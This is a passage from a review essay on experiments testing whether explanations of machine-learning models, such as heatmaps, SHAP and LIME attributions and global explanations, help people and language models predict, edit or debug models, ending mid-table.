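Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. Accuracy was significantly lower at 70 and 55 per cent overlap than at 100. The difference between 85 and 100 per cent overlap was not significant, but the drop could still have been more than 10 points. The heatmap loses most of its value somewhere between 100 and 70 per cent overlap, and reducing the overlap further has little effect.

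The averages don't show how much participants differed. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 classifications, while many others did little better than guessing. Only 12 of those 23 could correctly name the pattern. In the groups with 70 and 55 per cent overlap, nobody predicted more than 15 classifications correctly.

Single-decision explanations can therefore fail for both of the suspected reasons. A fairly small error in the explanation can stop people from learning a simple rule, and a fully correct explanation can still leave more than half of its readers unable to predict the AI reliably. The heatmap showed participants which areas mattered, but they had to work out for themselves what to look for there. When asked about the AI's pattern, six people in the group with correct heatmaps described only the highlighted areas and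 did not mention the curve.

Nobody knows how much overlap LIME or SHAP would achieve on a real network, so it is unclear which of these groups resembles their users. Without a group that saw no heatmaps, the experiment also cannot show whether a poor heatmap is worse than none. Because each participant's heatmaps were as accurate in practice as in the test, the results don't show whether the shift made the rule harder to learn or to apply.

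In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) had participants study 20 examples of a classifier's decisions with a heatmap, a bar chart or no explanation, then predict its decisions on new sentences. The classifier judged whether restaurant reviews were positive by adding up a fixed score for each word. It was not a neural network, and explanations based on those scores were faithful by construction. The type of explanation affected how predictable participants felt the classifier was, but had no significant effect on how well they predicted it.

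The study had only 25 people per version of the interface, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The charts also showed how much each word mattered but not whether it counted as positive or negative. Like the heatmaps for foxes, they left out part of what a reader needed to make a prediction.

### Language models in place of people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers ask a language model to make the predictions instead. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) is an automated test of this kind, with yes/no questions on 12 topics related to AI safety, such as moral dilemmas and hiring decisions. The questions have no correct answer, so the predictor cannot succeed through general knowledge alone.

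GPT-4 had to predict how likely each of two small language models was to answer "yes". For every test question, it saw the ten most similar practice questions with the model's answers and, in some versions, an explanation of each answer. There was no explanation for the test question itself. If the model answers "yes" with probability y and GPT-4 predicts ŷ, the error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

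y log(y/ŷ) + (1 − y) log((1 − y)/(1 − ŷ)).

A perfect prediction has an error of zero, and predicting 0.6 when the true probability is 0.8 gives an error of about 0.09.

Mills and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation: a similar question that the model answered differently, the model's own written reasons, and lists of important words chosen by two attribution methods, including integrated gradients. GPT-4 saw ten explained cases similar to the one it had to predict, but no kind of explanation reliably improved its predictions. Without explanations, its average error was 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other. With them, it was 0.09 to 0.10 for the first model and 0.08 to 0.10 for the second.

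This was not because GPT-4 can't use explanations. When the researchers replaced the language model with a simple formula, a rough description of it reduced GPT-4's error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights reduced it to 0.16. They also gave a sample of the questions to ten people, who each spent 40 hours on the task. Explanations did not clearly help these people overall, but some did help them with the questions about hiring, where GPT-4 did equally well without any. GPT-4 was also more accurate than the people on almost every topic, so a method that doesn't help a language model might still help a person.

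Explanations that language models write themselves have done better in later tests. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, they improved other models' predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared them with attributions turned into sentences. Three language models answered questions about short passages from Wikipedia. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, with or without an explanation of the first answer. The table shows how many percentage points each type of explanation added to the share of answers predicted exactly.

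| Explanation of the first answer | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential word or phrase | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Reasons written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Attributions helped when they pointed to a whole sentence but not when they pointed to single words. Rewording them more fluently made them no more useful. Step-by-step reasoning helped most. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other models' answers by an average of 18.2. About three quarters of the gain therefore seems to come from information about the passage that is relevant to any model.

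In one published example, GPT-5-mini had to predict a model's answer to a question about when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded. The model's earlier reasoning included the fact that the passage contained no such office. GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer, but it relied on this fact about the passage to do so.

The size of the benefit also depends on which language model makes the predictions. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used general knowledge questions and altered versions of them. Explanations raised the weaker of two language models' prediction accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15, because the stronger one already predicted well without them. Human participants also predicted more accurately with explanations. Reasons written after the answer helped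 the language models slightly more than step-by-step reasoning did, the opposite of the result for Wikipedia passages.

A language model may also predict the classifier's decisions without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, replicated and extended an automated test called ConSim, using attributions, written reasons and concept-based explanations. As in Hase and Bansal's experiment, the classifier was wrong about half of the test cases, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score about 50 per cent. On several data sets, language models given only a description of the task and the names of the classes scored over 70 per cent, which means they matched the classifier on at least 40 per cent of its mistakes. Balancing the test cases is therefore a weaker safeguard when the predictor tends to make the same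 mistakes as the model it is predicting.

Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1" prevents this shortcut but creates another. Poché and colleagues invented an explanation that only reveals which class name each label replaces. It contains no information about how the classifier works, but it scored higher than all the real concept-based methods. They recommend including such a dummy explanation in every test of this kind and using several language models as predictors.

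With these precautions, automated tests can show whether an explanation contains information that a capable reader could use, which makes them an easy way to discard explanations that contain none. They cannot show whether a person would notice the information, remember it after 16 examples or mistakenly apply it where it doesn't hold. They also present attributions as text, although people usually see them as heatmaps or charts.

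### What would settle the question

Researchers test explanations more often without people than with them. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 11 per cent included a user study, while 56 per cent claimed to test faithfulness. Measured faithfulness did not predict usefulness in Colin and colleagues' experiment, and fully correct explanations were not enough for most participants in Baer and colleagues' experiment.

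A decisive experiment would use a real network on a task where general knowledge is little help. People would be randomly assigned to study the same examples with no explanations, uninformative ones or real ones, and then be tested without explanations. Another group should learn both which parts of an image affect the network's decision and what the network responds to in those parts. This would test Colin and colleagues' account of their results for foxes.

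Such an experiment would also have to be much larger than the existing ones. If accuracy varies between people as much as it did in Baer and colleagues' two best groups, the experiment would need roughly 200 to 350 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement of 5 percentage points. Colin and colleagues had about 30 per group.

Finally, the test inputs should lie at known distances from the explained cases, from slightly altered copies to completely different inputs. Advocates claim only that single-decision explanations are accurate near the explained case, while critics worry about what readers infer further away. Existing experiments either report one score for inputs at all distances or compare forward and counterfactual tests, which also differ in how much people have to remember. If the benefit shrank steadily with distance, designers could state alongside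 each explanation how far readers can safely apply it.

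## Single-decision and global explanations compared in the same experiments

An experiment like that would show whether single-decision explanations are better than none. A developer or auditor choosing between tools also needs to know whether single-decision explanations are better than global ones.

Few experiments have tested both single-decision and global explanations, and the two most informative seem to contradict each other. In one, global explanations of an image network did not help people predict its behavior, but adding single-decision explanations helped a lot. In the other, people learned something they could use later from global explanations of a text network, but not from single-decision ones.

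Such contradictions are common. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reviewed 37 user studies in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*. In some studies, global information about a model made people less likely to accept wrong advice, and in others it had no effect. They suspect that researchers pay too little attention to what the task requires, and the two experiments support this.

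### Predicting whether a network sees a zebra

Schrouff and colleagues tested their concept scores with 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners. These scores measure how much a concept, such as stripes, contributes to a prediction. The network was Inception-v3, trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. For each of 40 images, participants said whether they would label it "zebra" and whether they expected the network to do so. Many of the images were difficult cases, such as a cross between a zebra and a donkey.

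All participants learned that the network recognised 92 per cent of the zebras in a standard collection. They also saw some training images and three of the network's predictions, one of which was wrong. Twenty-seven participants received nothing else. Another 28 also saw a global explanation, which showed how the scores of six concepts varied across many zebra pictures. They read in the accompanying text that the network relied mostly on stripes and on the presence of an animal. The remaining 23 saw all this and the six concept scores for the image they were judging.

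The table shows the share of the network's answers that each group predicted correctly. An image counts as hard to label if fewer than 80 per cent of participants agreed on whether it showed a zebra.

| Explanations | All 40 images | Network right (19) | Network wrong (11) | Hard to label (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Global | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Global and single-decision | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

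(In the first and last rows, the figures for the three kinds of image average to 3 or 4 points less than the overall figure, but the pattern is the same.)

The group with both kinds of explanation did significantly better overall. Its members also agreed with each other more about what the network would do, scoring 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The group without explanations scored 0.35, and the group with only global explanations scored 0.28. The global explanation alone may have done slight harm, although that difference would not be statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

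The global explanation's small effect is unsurprising, since most people would guess that a network recognizes a zebra as an animal with stripes. Schrouff and colleagues also point out that their task was inherently local. Every question was about one image, and an average over typical zebras does little to explain a decision about a zebra-donkey cross.

The gain from single-decision explanations is harder to interpret, because participants could see the scores for the image they were asked about. The scores measure contributions to the "zebra" prediction, and they were all close to zero for the donkey cross, which the network did not label "zebra". Someone who noticed this could infer the answer from the scores without learning how the network works. Hase and Bansal identified this problem in forward simulation.

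On the images the network got wrong, the improvement from 0.68 to 0.74 was not significant. With only 11 such images, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit. Still, if everyone had read the answer off the scores, they would have done well on these images too.

Most of the gain came from images that the network classified correctly. At least 80 per cent of participants agreed with the network about each of these, so participants would have averaged at least 0.80 if they had all assumed that the network would classify each image as they did. People without explanations averaged only 0.66 because they expected too many mistakes. Seeing the scores for each image raised the average to about what that assumption would have given, without making people worse at predicting the network's mistakes.

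Some participants said they had combined the single-decision and global explanations, giving more weight to a concept's score for an image if the concept mattered for zebras in general. No group saw only single-decision explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether adding the global explanation helped.

### Editing hotel reviews to lower a network's confidence

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, took the explanations away before testing people. Their models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are right only about 60 per cent of the time on this task, so common sense is little help in predicting a model's answers. The main model, a neural network for text called BERT, was right 89.8 per cent of the time.

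The 173 crowd workers, in seven groups of about 25, each worked through 20 practice reviews and 10 test reviews. They took one test review after every two practice reviews, so that they had less to remember. For each review, they first guessed the model's answer, then had three minutes to edit the text to make the model less confident in its answer. They could watch the confidence change as they typed. The edits had to leave the guest's experience the same, so workers could change "My husband and I" to "We" but could not invent unfriendly staff.

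During practice, highlighted words showed which parts of the review influenced the model's answer. Two groups saw single-decision explanations of BERT, from LIME or integrated gradients. For the global explanations, the researchers trained a linear model to imitate BERT, using BERT's answers on about 13,700 other hotel reviews. It matched BERT's answer on 88.2 per cent of them. The linear model gives each word one weight that applies in every review. One group saw words highlighted by these weights, and another also saw a list of the 20 words that counted most towards each class.

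The table shows the results for BERT. Cuts in confidence are in percentage points, and a reversal means that the edits changed BERT's answer.

| Explanation during practice | Answers predicted (%) | Cut in confidence, practice | Cut in confidence, test | Answers reversed, test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1 | 10.7 | 9.2 | 12.4 |
| LIME | 56.4 | 10.2 | 6.1 | 7.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6 | 16.5 | 10.4 | 13.6 |
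| Weights from the linear imitation | 60.5 | 22.6 | 14.9 | 21.3 |
| Weights and word list | 55.7 | 29.9 | 23.6 | 31.6 |

LIME did not help at any stage. Integrated gradients helped people while they could see the highlights, but not in the test. In the test, people who had seen the weights and the word list cut BERT's confidence by an estimated 14.3 points more than people without explanations did (95 per cent confidence interval 8.7 to 19.9). Arora and colleagues conclude that the weights alone helped too, but the evidence for that is weaker because the interval around the estimated benefit of 5.0 points includes zero (−0.7 to 10.7).

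No explanation made people significantly better at predicting BERT's answers. Participants guessed each answer before they saw any explanation of it, so the highlights could not reveal it. The result was the same for a logistic regression explained with its own coefficients. People who saw the coefficients correctly predicted 54.5 per cent of its answers, compared with 53.1 per cent for people who did not. The coefficients describe that model exactly, so their failure to help cannot be due to unfaithfulness.

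Arora and colleagues suggest that people can learn a few of a model's associations without knowing how the model combines them. A reader can make a useful edit by knowing just one association, for example that BERT links "My family" with fake reviews, but has to weigh all the words in a review against each other to predict the model's answer.

The word list may have worked well because it suggests words to add, which has little to do with scope. Highlighting can only mark words already in the review. In the test, 18.2 per cent of the word-list group's insertions contained a word from the list. Averaging LIME's scores over many reviews could also produce such a list, but no group saw a list made this way.

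### How both results can be true

Predicting the network's answers was the only task the two experiments shared, and global explanations did not improve people's predictions in either one. The experiments seem to conflict only when predictions in one are compared with edits in the other.

The zebra and hotel experiments also differ in when participants could see the explanations. People judging zebras had scores for the image in front of them, while people taking the hotel test had only what they remembered from other reviews. A word's LIME score can change from one review to the next, but its weight in the linear imitation is always the same, so participants could learn the same thing about a word from every practice review that contained it. A single-decision explanation may therefore be more useful while it is on the screen, and a global one more useful afterwards. Consistent with this,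 integrated gradients raised the average cut in confidence by 5.8 points in practice, but by only 1.2 points in the test.

The form and content of the explanations also matter. The zebra explanation used six broad concepts and probably matched what people already believed, whereas the word list was specific and contained information that few would have guessed. A global explanation of a less predictable image network might have done better, and a list of obvious words such as "clean" and "friendly" might have done worse.

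John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, found a similar split within one experiment. He asked 400 adults in France to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of 1,500 euros. One group of 100 saw no explanation. Two groups saw single-decision explanations of a small neural network. One of these groups saw Shapley attributions, and the other saw counterfactuals showing which loan amount and duration the algorithm would have accepted. The fourth group saw a global explanation, the complete points table of a logistic regression.

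Participants then answered two questions of each of three kinds. The table shows the average number of correct answers out of two.

| Explanation | Which features counted for or against this applicant | How to change the request | What would happen if other features were different |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.06 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Points table | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.22 |
| Shapley attributions | 1.52 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
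| Counterfactuals | 1.16 | 1.05 | 0.56 |

People with Shapley attributions knew most about the refusal, but they were no better than people without explanations at predicting what would happen if other features were different. The points table helped with all three kinds of question, especially those about changing the request. Common sense could mislead people there, because asking for more money (3,500 euros) improved the chance of approval.

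People did worse on the third kind of question with counterfactuals than with no explanation. John-Mathews suggests that the counterfactuals drew attention to the amount and duration and away from everything else. The questions in the last column were about property and past loans.

These results fit the claim that single-decision explanations are accurate for one case and teach little beyond it, but they do not prove it. The points table described a logistic regression, while the other two explanations described a neural network, and a logistic regression may be easier to learn. To limit this problem, John-Mathews chose an applicant for whom both models had the same attributions, and the models were about equally accurate overall. The two models could still respond differently when a feature changed.

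### Adding one kind of explanation to the other

Many tools show global and single-decision explanations together, so knowing what each adds is useful. The zebra experiment suggests that single-decision explanations can add a lot to a global one. Three other studies are relevant, but only one explained neural networks, and it had no human participants.

In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had language models predict the answers of three kinds of neural network that classify texts. Global explanations listed the concepts that mattered for each class, while single-decision explanations listed those that mattered for one example. The language models saw no explanations of the test inputs. Across more than 24,000 combinations of data, networks and methods, single-decision explanations did not seem to help once the language model had the global one.

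Even the global explanations helped only when the researchers replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0". Their follow-up study showed that an explanation can then score highly just by revealing which name each label stands for. A list of concepts for each class could easily do this. If "Class_0" goes with words like "operation" and "patient", it is probably "Surgeon". Once a language model has worked that out, single-decision explanations may have little to add. *ConSim* is therefore weak evidence that global explanations teach more about how a network decides. It also had no condition with single-decision explanations alone.

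Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020), in *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis*, got a more encouraging result from 30 data scientists. The model was a random forest that predicted acute kidney injury in patients with COVID-19. Participants judged whether its predictions for 12 patients were correct, and half of the predictions were wrong. Participants could always look at global explanations, which included a ranking of features by importance and charts of the average effect of the top two.

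For each patient, participants first saw one attribution chart and answered. They then saw a curve showing how the prediction would change with the patient's most important feature, and answered again. Finally, they saw Shapley values and a second curve. Between the first and last answers, accuracy rose from 52.2 to 65.8 per cent and "I don't know" answers fell from 12.8 to 5.2 per cent. In 19.2 per cent of cases, participants said that comparing single-decision with global explanations had influenced them most.

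All participants went through the same steps, so part of the improvement may come from thinking about each patient three times. The researchers had also chosen patients about whom three experts agreed after seeing all the explanations, which favoured the final step. More explanations did not always help, since accuracy fell for one patient when participants saw the first curve and for another at the last step. Of the 21 people who answered a question about possible drawbacks, 15 mentioned having too much to take in.

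In *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, Radensky, Downey and colleagues studied a linear model that recommends computer science papers. The global explanation listed the 80 words that counted most towards a recommendation, while a single-decision explanation listed the two to four words that counted most for one paper. In the first of two studies, 15 researchers tried each kind separately and 15 others used both together. Those with both felt more able to say how the system should improve, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

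The second study, also with 30 people, measured how well participants picked out irrelevant recommendations and predicted which of three new papers the system would rank last. Neither kind of explanation was significantly better, nor was the combination. On one of the two topics, people with both kinds took longer to find irrelevant papers, but no version had a clear advantage in a follow-up with time limits. The titles and abstracts may have given participants most of the information they needed, so the study is weak evidence about models that are harder to understand.

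In the first study, people who had both kinds of explanation opened an average of 2.7 single-decision explanations each, compared with 9.3 for people who had no global explanation. The layout was partly responsible, since people with both kinds had to open each one separately. Still, giving people both kinds does not guarantee that they will use both.

### What people prefer and what they get right

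Two further studies compare the scopes directly, and neither used a neural network. Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, showed people explanations of a patient's predicted risk of heart disease. The single-decision version stated the rule that applied to the patient. The global version listed all the decision tree's rules for high risk and pointed out the one that applied. Participants then marked which features the model had used, and their error was the share of features they got wrong.

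| Explanation | Error, simpler tree | Error, larger tree | Rated understanding, simpler tree | Rated understanding, larger tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-decision | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Global | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.74 |

Of the 49 people in the analysis, 38 belonged to groups that rated the global explanations highest, yet participants made more than twice as many errors with them. This was partly because the global question was harder. The correct answer was the few features in one rule after a single-decision explanation, but every feature in the tree after a global one. Each version also used a different tree. For both reasons, the errors do not show that global explanations teach people less, but the ratings again show that people can feel they understand an explanation they have misread.

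The wording caused some of the errors. When a feature had an unexpected value for a high-risk patient, the explanation introduced it with "even if". About half or more of the participants left that feature out, although the model had used it.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, reanalysed two experiments in which 242 people decided on loan or job applications with advice from a model. The models were a random forest and another ensemble of decision trees. When the model was right, the odds of a correct decision were 1.46 times as high with a single-decision explanation as with a "model-centric" one, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to 59 per cent. High model confidence had a larger effect, multiplying the odds by 2.83, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to 74 per cent.

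This analysis covered only cases in which the model was right, so a correct decision was the same as following the advice. An explanation that merely made the advice more persuasive would have scored well. When the model was wrong and had low confidence, single-decision explanations made people who do not particularly enjoy hard thinking less likely to copy the mistake, but made those who do enjoy it more likely to. This finding rests on only 133 decisions and is barely significant (p = 0.041), so it is too weak to justify tailoring explanations to personality.

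The comparison of scopes is also doubtful because the loan experiment, which supplied half of the data, used Anchor rules as its "model-centric" explanations. Each Anchor rule explains a single prediction, so this experiment compared two kinds of single-decision explanation.

### Separating scope from method

Almost all of these experiments changed something else along with the scope, such as the model, the form of the explanation or the amount of information. *Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024) came closer to isolating scope because every explanation it tested had the same form. Each gave people a few factors to multiply by a house's features to estimate the price a model would predict.

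A global explanation might add $17,000 per bathroom for every house. A middle-scope explanation splits the houses into groups and gives each group its own factors. Bo and colleagues propose an incremental version, which gives the factors for typical houses and then the changes for unusual ones, such as another $51,000 per bathroom in large houses. A single-decision explanation gives each house its own factors.

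Global and single-decision explanations still differ when they have the same form. With n factors per explanation, a reader has n numbers to learn from a global explanation, but 20n from single-decision explanations of 20 houses. Bo and colleagues therefore rate global explanations as the easiest to remember and single-decision ones as the hardest, but they rate single-decision explanations as the most faithful and global ones as the least. If they are right, single-decision explanations should help most while they are on the screen, as the zebra and hotel experiments together suggest. Differences in memorability and faithfulness are part of scope, so experimenters cannot remove them, but they can measure how accurate each explanation is on the test inputs and report that with people's scores.

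A better experiment would use one network, one explanation method and four groups of participants, who would see no explanations, only single-decision ones, only global ones, or both. The concept scores from the zebra experiment would suit this because a class's score is the average of its images' scores. Both kinds of explanation could use the same concepts and charts. The group with only single-decision explanations would show whether the global ones contributed anything to the 0.82.

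Each group would take one test with the explanations still available and one without them. In the first test, participants should see explanations for the original images only and predict the network's answers for altered versions, so that the scores cannot reveal the answers.

The questions should also vary in scope. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) pairs both kinds of explanation with both local and global questions. A local question has a separate answer for each input, such as whether the network will call this picture a zebra, while a global question has one answer for the whole network, such as whether it relies on the background. Participants would therefore have to judge several networks to answer more than one global question. An experiment without global questions would favour single-decision explanations, as the zebra task did.

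An experiment with four groups need not be much larger than one with two. If comparing two groups takes 200 to 350 people in each, as in the earlier estimate for a 5-point improvement, then 100 to 175 in each of the four would be enough to measure the average benefit of each kind of explanation, because half of all participants would see single-decision explanations and half would see global ones, with one group seeing both and another neither. Detecting a 5-point difference between the benefit of having both kinds and the sum of their separate benefits would take four times as many people.

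The hotel experiment needs a smaller addition: one more group that practises with a list of the 20 words with the highest average LIME scores for each class. If this group edited the test reviews as successfully as the group with the linear imitation's list, the advantage would come from having a general list, not from the method that produced it.

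## Do explanations help analysts do their work?

Most participants in the experiments so far were volunteers or crowd workers, and many had to predict a model's outputs. Analysts who review payments or test models for a living have more experience and a different goal. An explanation could help them understand the model, decide more cases correctly or work faster.

### Fraud analysts at work

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations on professional fraud analysts. An online retailer used a random forest, not a neural network, to give every card transaction a fraud score from 0 to 1,000. The retailer automatically approved most transactions scoring below 500 and rejected most of those above 617. Analysts reviewed the ones in between, for which the model's predictions were least certain.

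All three analysts available for this work took part. They could approve a transaction, reject it or escalate it to a senior colleague, who might phone the customer. They reviewed 500 past transactions in each of seven conditions. In the first they saw only the transaction data, and in the second they also saw the model's score. In three more they saw the data, the score and an explanation from LIME, TreeSHAP (a version of SHAP for decision trees) or a similar method called TreeInterpreter. Each explanation listed six features and showed whether each one raised or lowered the score. The last two conditions used fake explanations. One listed random features, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

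The researchers measured decisions by the money they would cost the retailer. Percent dollar regret (PDR) is the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions:

PDR = Σ c_i v_i / Σ over legitimate transactions of (1 + λ) v_i.

Here v_i is the value of transaction i, and λ = 3 is the customer's expected future spending as a multiple of that value. The cost c_i is 0 for a correct decision and 3 for an approved fraud. For a blocked legitimate purchase it is 0.5 + 0.1λ = 0.8, because the retailer has a 50 per cent chance of losing the sale and a 10 per cent chance of losing the customer. Blocking a legitimate $100 order costs $80, and approving a fraudulent one costs $300. The researchers counted each escalated transaction as a correct decision but added ten minutes to its time.

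| What analysts saw | Revenue lost (%) | Average time (seconds) | Accuracy (%) | Fraud caught (%) | Escalated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 48.6 | 5.9 |
| Data and score | 8.9 | 51.3 | 82.2 | 49.3 | 2.2 |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7 | 67.3 | 81.9 | 38.4 | 3.2 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 65.6 | 80.9 | 40.5 | 2.8 |
| With LIME | 11.6 | 57.7 | 83.2 | 38.7 | 2.6 |
| With random features | 9.0 | 56.3 | 82.7 | 38.7 | 1.2 |
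| With irrelevant features | 9.7 | 62.2 | 81.2 | 29.9 | 1.6 |

The score cut escalations by 63 per cent and the average time by 28 seconds. About 22 of those seconds came from the ten-minute penalty on escalations, so the analysts' own work became only slightly faster. The score also made their decisions more accurate, almost entirely because they blocked fewer legitimate purchases. They caught no more fraud, and missing fraud is the expensive mistake, so the amount of money lost did not change significantly.

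Adding explanations to the score did not significantly change the money lost, the accuracy or the escalation rate, and both TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter made analysts significantly slower. Analysts made no better decisions with real explanations than with fake ones. Yet they said they were sure of their decision 27 to 36 per cent of the time with real explanations, compared with 24 per cent with the score alone.

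The conditions came in a fixed order, with data first, then the score, then explanations. Practice may explain some of the improvement with the score, but it cannot explain why analysts became slower when they were given explanations. The results on fraud detection are less conclusive because each condition included only about 75 fraudulent transactions. The drop from 49 per cent caught to around 39 per cent could be chance, or the explanations could have made analysts worse at detecting fraud.

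In interviews afterwards, the analysts said that explanations sometimes pointed them to useful parts of the data. They also wanted context that an explanation of one decision doesn't provide: how the highlighted features related to their organisation's past decisions, and how accurate the explanations had been for earlier transactions.

### Why an earlier experiment found a benefit

Sérgio Jesus and colleagues published an earlier experiment with the same analysts and retailer in 2021. In it, the score made analysts faster but much less accurate. Adding explanations restored much of the lost accuracy but made the analysts somewhat slower.

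Jesus and colleagues had selected transactions so that half were fraudulent, but Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the real rate of 15 per cent. They also added the option to escalate, measured decisions by cost instead of accuracy, and used 500 transactions per condition instead of 200 or 300.

The two studies also disagree about accuracy, so the new measure cannot have reversed the conclusion. The fraud rate is a more likely cause. Analysts who expect most suspicious transactions to be legitimate will approve too many when half are fraudulent, and anything that changes how willing they are to approve can then greatly affect accuracy. At the real fraud rate, someone who approved everything would be right 85 per cent of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. But if fraudulent and legitimate orders had the same average value, this person would lose about 13 per cent of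 possible revenue, more than the analysts did. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure for this job, whichever study is right about explanations.

The researchers changed all these things at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The earlier result may also have been partly due to chance, because it came from smaller samples.

In *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, two members of the team, Chen and Talwalkar (2023), describe a similar problem in matching papers to peer reviewers. Their experiment used a simplified task and participants who did not do this job. Most people who saw highlights from popular explanation methods found them helpful, but they made significantly worse decisions than people who saw only the model's score. A tool that gave people information about the case, by highlighting similar passages in the two documents, and did not explain the model led to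 better decisions than either the explanations or the score alone.

### Developers choosing and correcting image models

Developers have more reason than fraud analysts to care how a model works. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) gave people with machine learning experience two tasks that developers might face. In one, participants judged which of two neural networks meant to detect buses and trains would do better in particular settings and on particular images. One network had been trained on correct labels, and the other on photographs of cars, vans and trucks wrongly labelled as positive examples, which made it a car detector. In the other task, participants predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a network's answer.

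Participants studied 32 examples with or without heatmaps, and some also saw heatmaps during the test. The researchers tested two real methods, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, and an "oracle" heatmap that followed simple rules and strongly hinted at the right answer. The oracle highlighted most test images with the same answer in the same pattern, so it should have helped if people could use heatmaps at all. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

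| Heatmap | Choosing a network: examples only | Choosing a network: examples and test | Blurring: examples only | Blurring: examples and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0 | 48.9 | 65.3 | 63.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6 | 66.7 | 63.1 | 58.3 |
| Oracle | 72.2 | 75.6 | 54.2 | 68.1 |

People without heatmaps scored 67.8 per cent when choosing a network and 56.9 per cent when predicting the effect of blurring. Scores in the other versions of the tasks did not differ significantly from these after correction for multiple comparisons, even with the oracle. Judging by the reported percentages, only six or seven people took each version of each task, so the experiment could have missed large benefits. The oracle result is still a reason for caution, because participants interpreted its simple rules in very different ways.

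Im and colleagues conclude that explanations helped people describe the networks but did not help them decide. The evidence for this benefit is thin. In the first task, 42 per cent of people with the oracle mentioned that one network reacted to cars, compared with 17 per cent of those without heatmaps, but that is about five people out of twelve against one out of six. In the blurring task, the difference was larger and favoured people without heatmaps. Of these, 83 per cent noticed that blurring did not turn a negative answer into a positive one, compared with 12.5 per cent of those with real heatmaps. Some of those with real heatmaps instead described elaborate patterns, such as a network that responded to streaks of similar colour.

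Heatmaps let a developer look at a network but not change it. In *From Attribution to Action* (April 2026), Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues interviewed eight machine learning researchers and engineers as they used a tool that allowed both. The participants were investigating mistakes by CLIP, a neural network that matches images with text. The tool used a sparse autoencoder to break CLIP's activations down into internal features that people can more easily recognise, such as "woman" or visible text, and ranked these features by how much each contributed to the answer for one image.

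Participants first saw only the attributions. Then they could change a feature's activation a to

a′ = a(1 + m),

where m = −1 switches the feature off and m = 1 doubles it, and see the network's new answer. In one case, text written over an image had misled the network. In the other, replacing a man with a woman made it choose a lower-status job.

All eight people corrected both mistakes, in an average of 2.1 attempts for the first and 1.5 for the second. While they could only look at the attributions, two participants expressed strong trust in the explanations because they seemed plausible and coherent. Once they could change the features, six of the eight based their trust on how the network responded, which is a better reason for trust than plausibility. But one person corrected the text problem on the fourth attempt without recognising what was wrong, so it was possible to correct a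 mistake without understanding it.

The interviews cannot show that the tool makes debugging faster or more successful, because every participant succeeded, both faults were easy to see, and the cases came in a fixed order with no comparison group. A "correction" also meant only a new answer for one image. Three participants pointed out that a correction might not carry over to other images, and one asked for a score showing how each change affected the whole network. By contrast, developers who read averages over a whole data set can miss unusual cases.

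### Well-written accounts of attributions

Attributions may fail to help because the charts that show them are hard to read. Language models can turn attributions into fluent prose, and *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether these accounts improve decisions. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the accounts and also acted as the readers, and no people took part. The accounts explained an XGBoost model, an ensemble of decision trees that forecast a household's weekly electricity use from figures for earlier weeks.

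Readers always saw the input data and the forecast, and in the comparisons below they also saw SHAP attributions. In four of the five tasks, they judged how large the forecast's error was or how the forecast would change if an input changed. In the fifth, the researchers changed the earlier figures so that they didn't fit the season, and readers judged whether the resulting forecasts were reliable.

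| Task | Correct without account (%) | Correct with account (%) |
|---|---|---|
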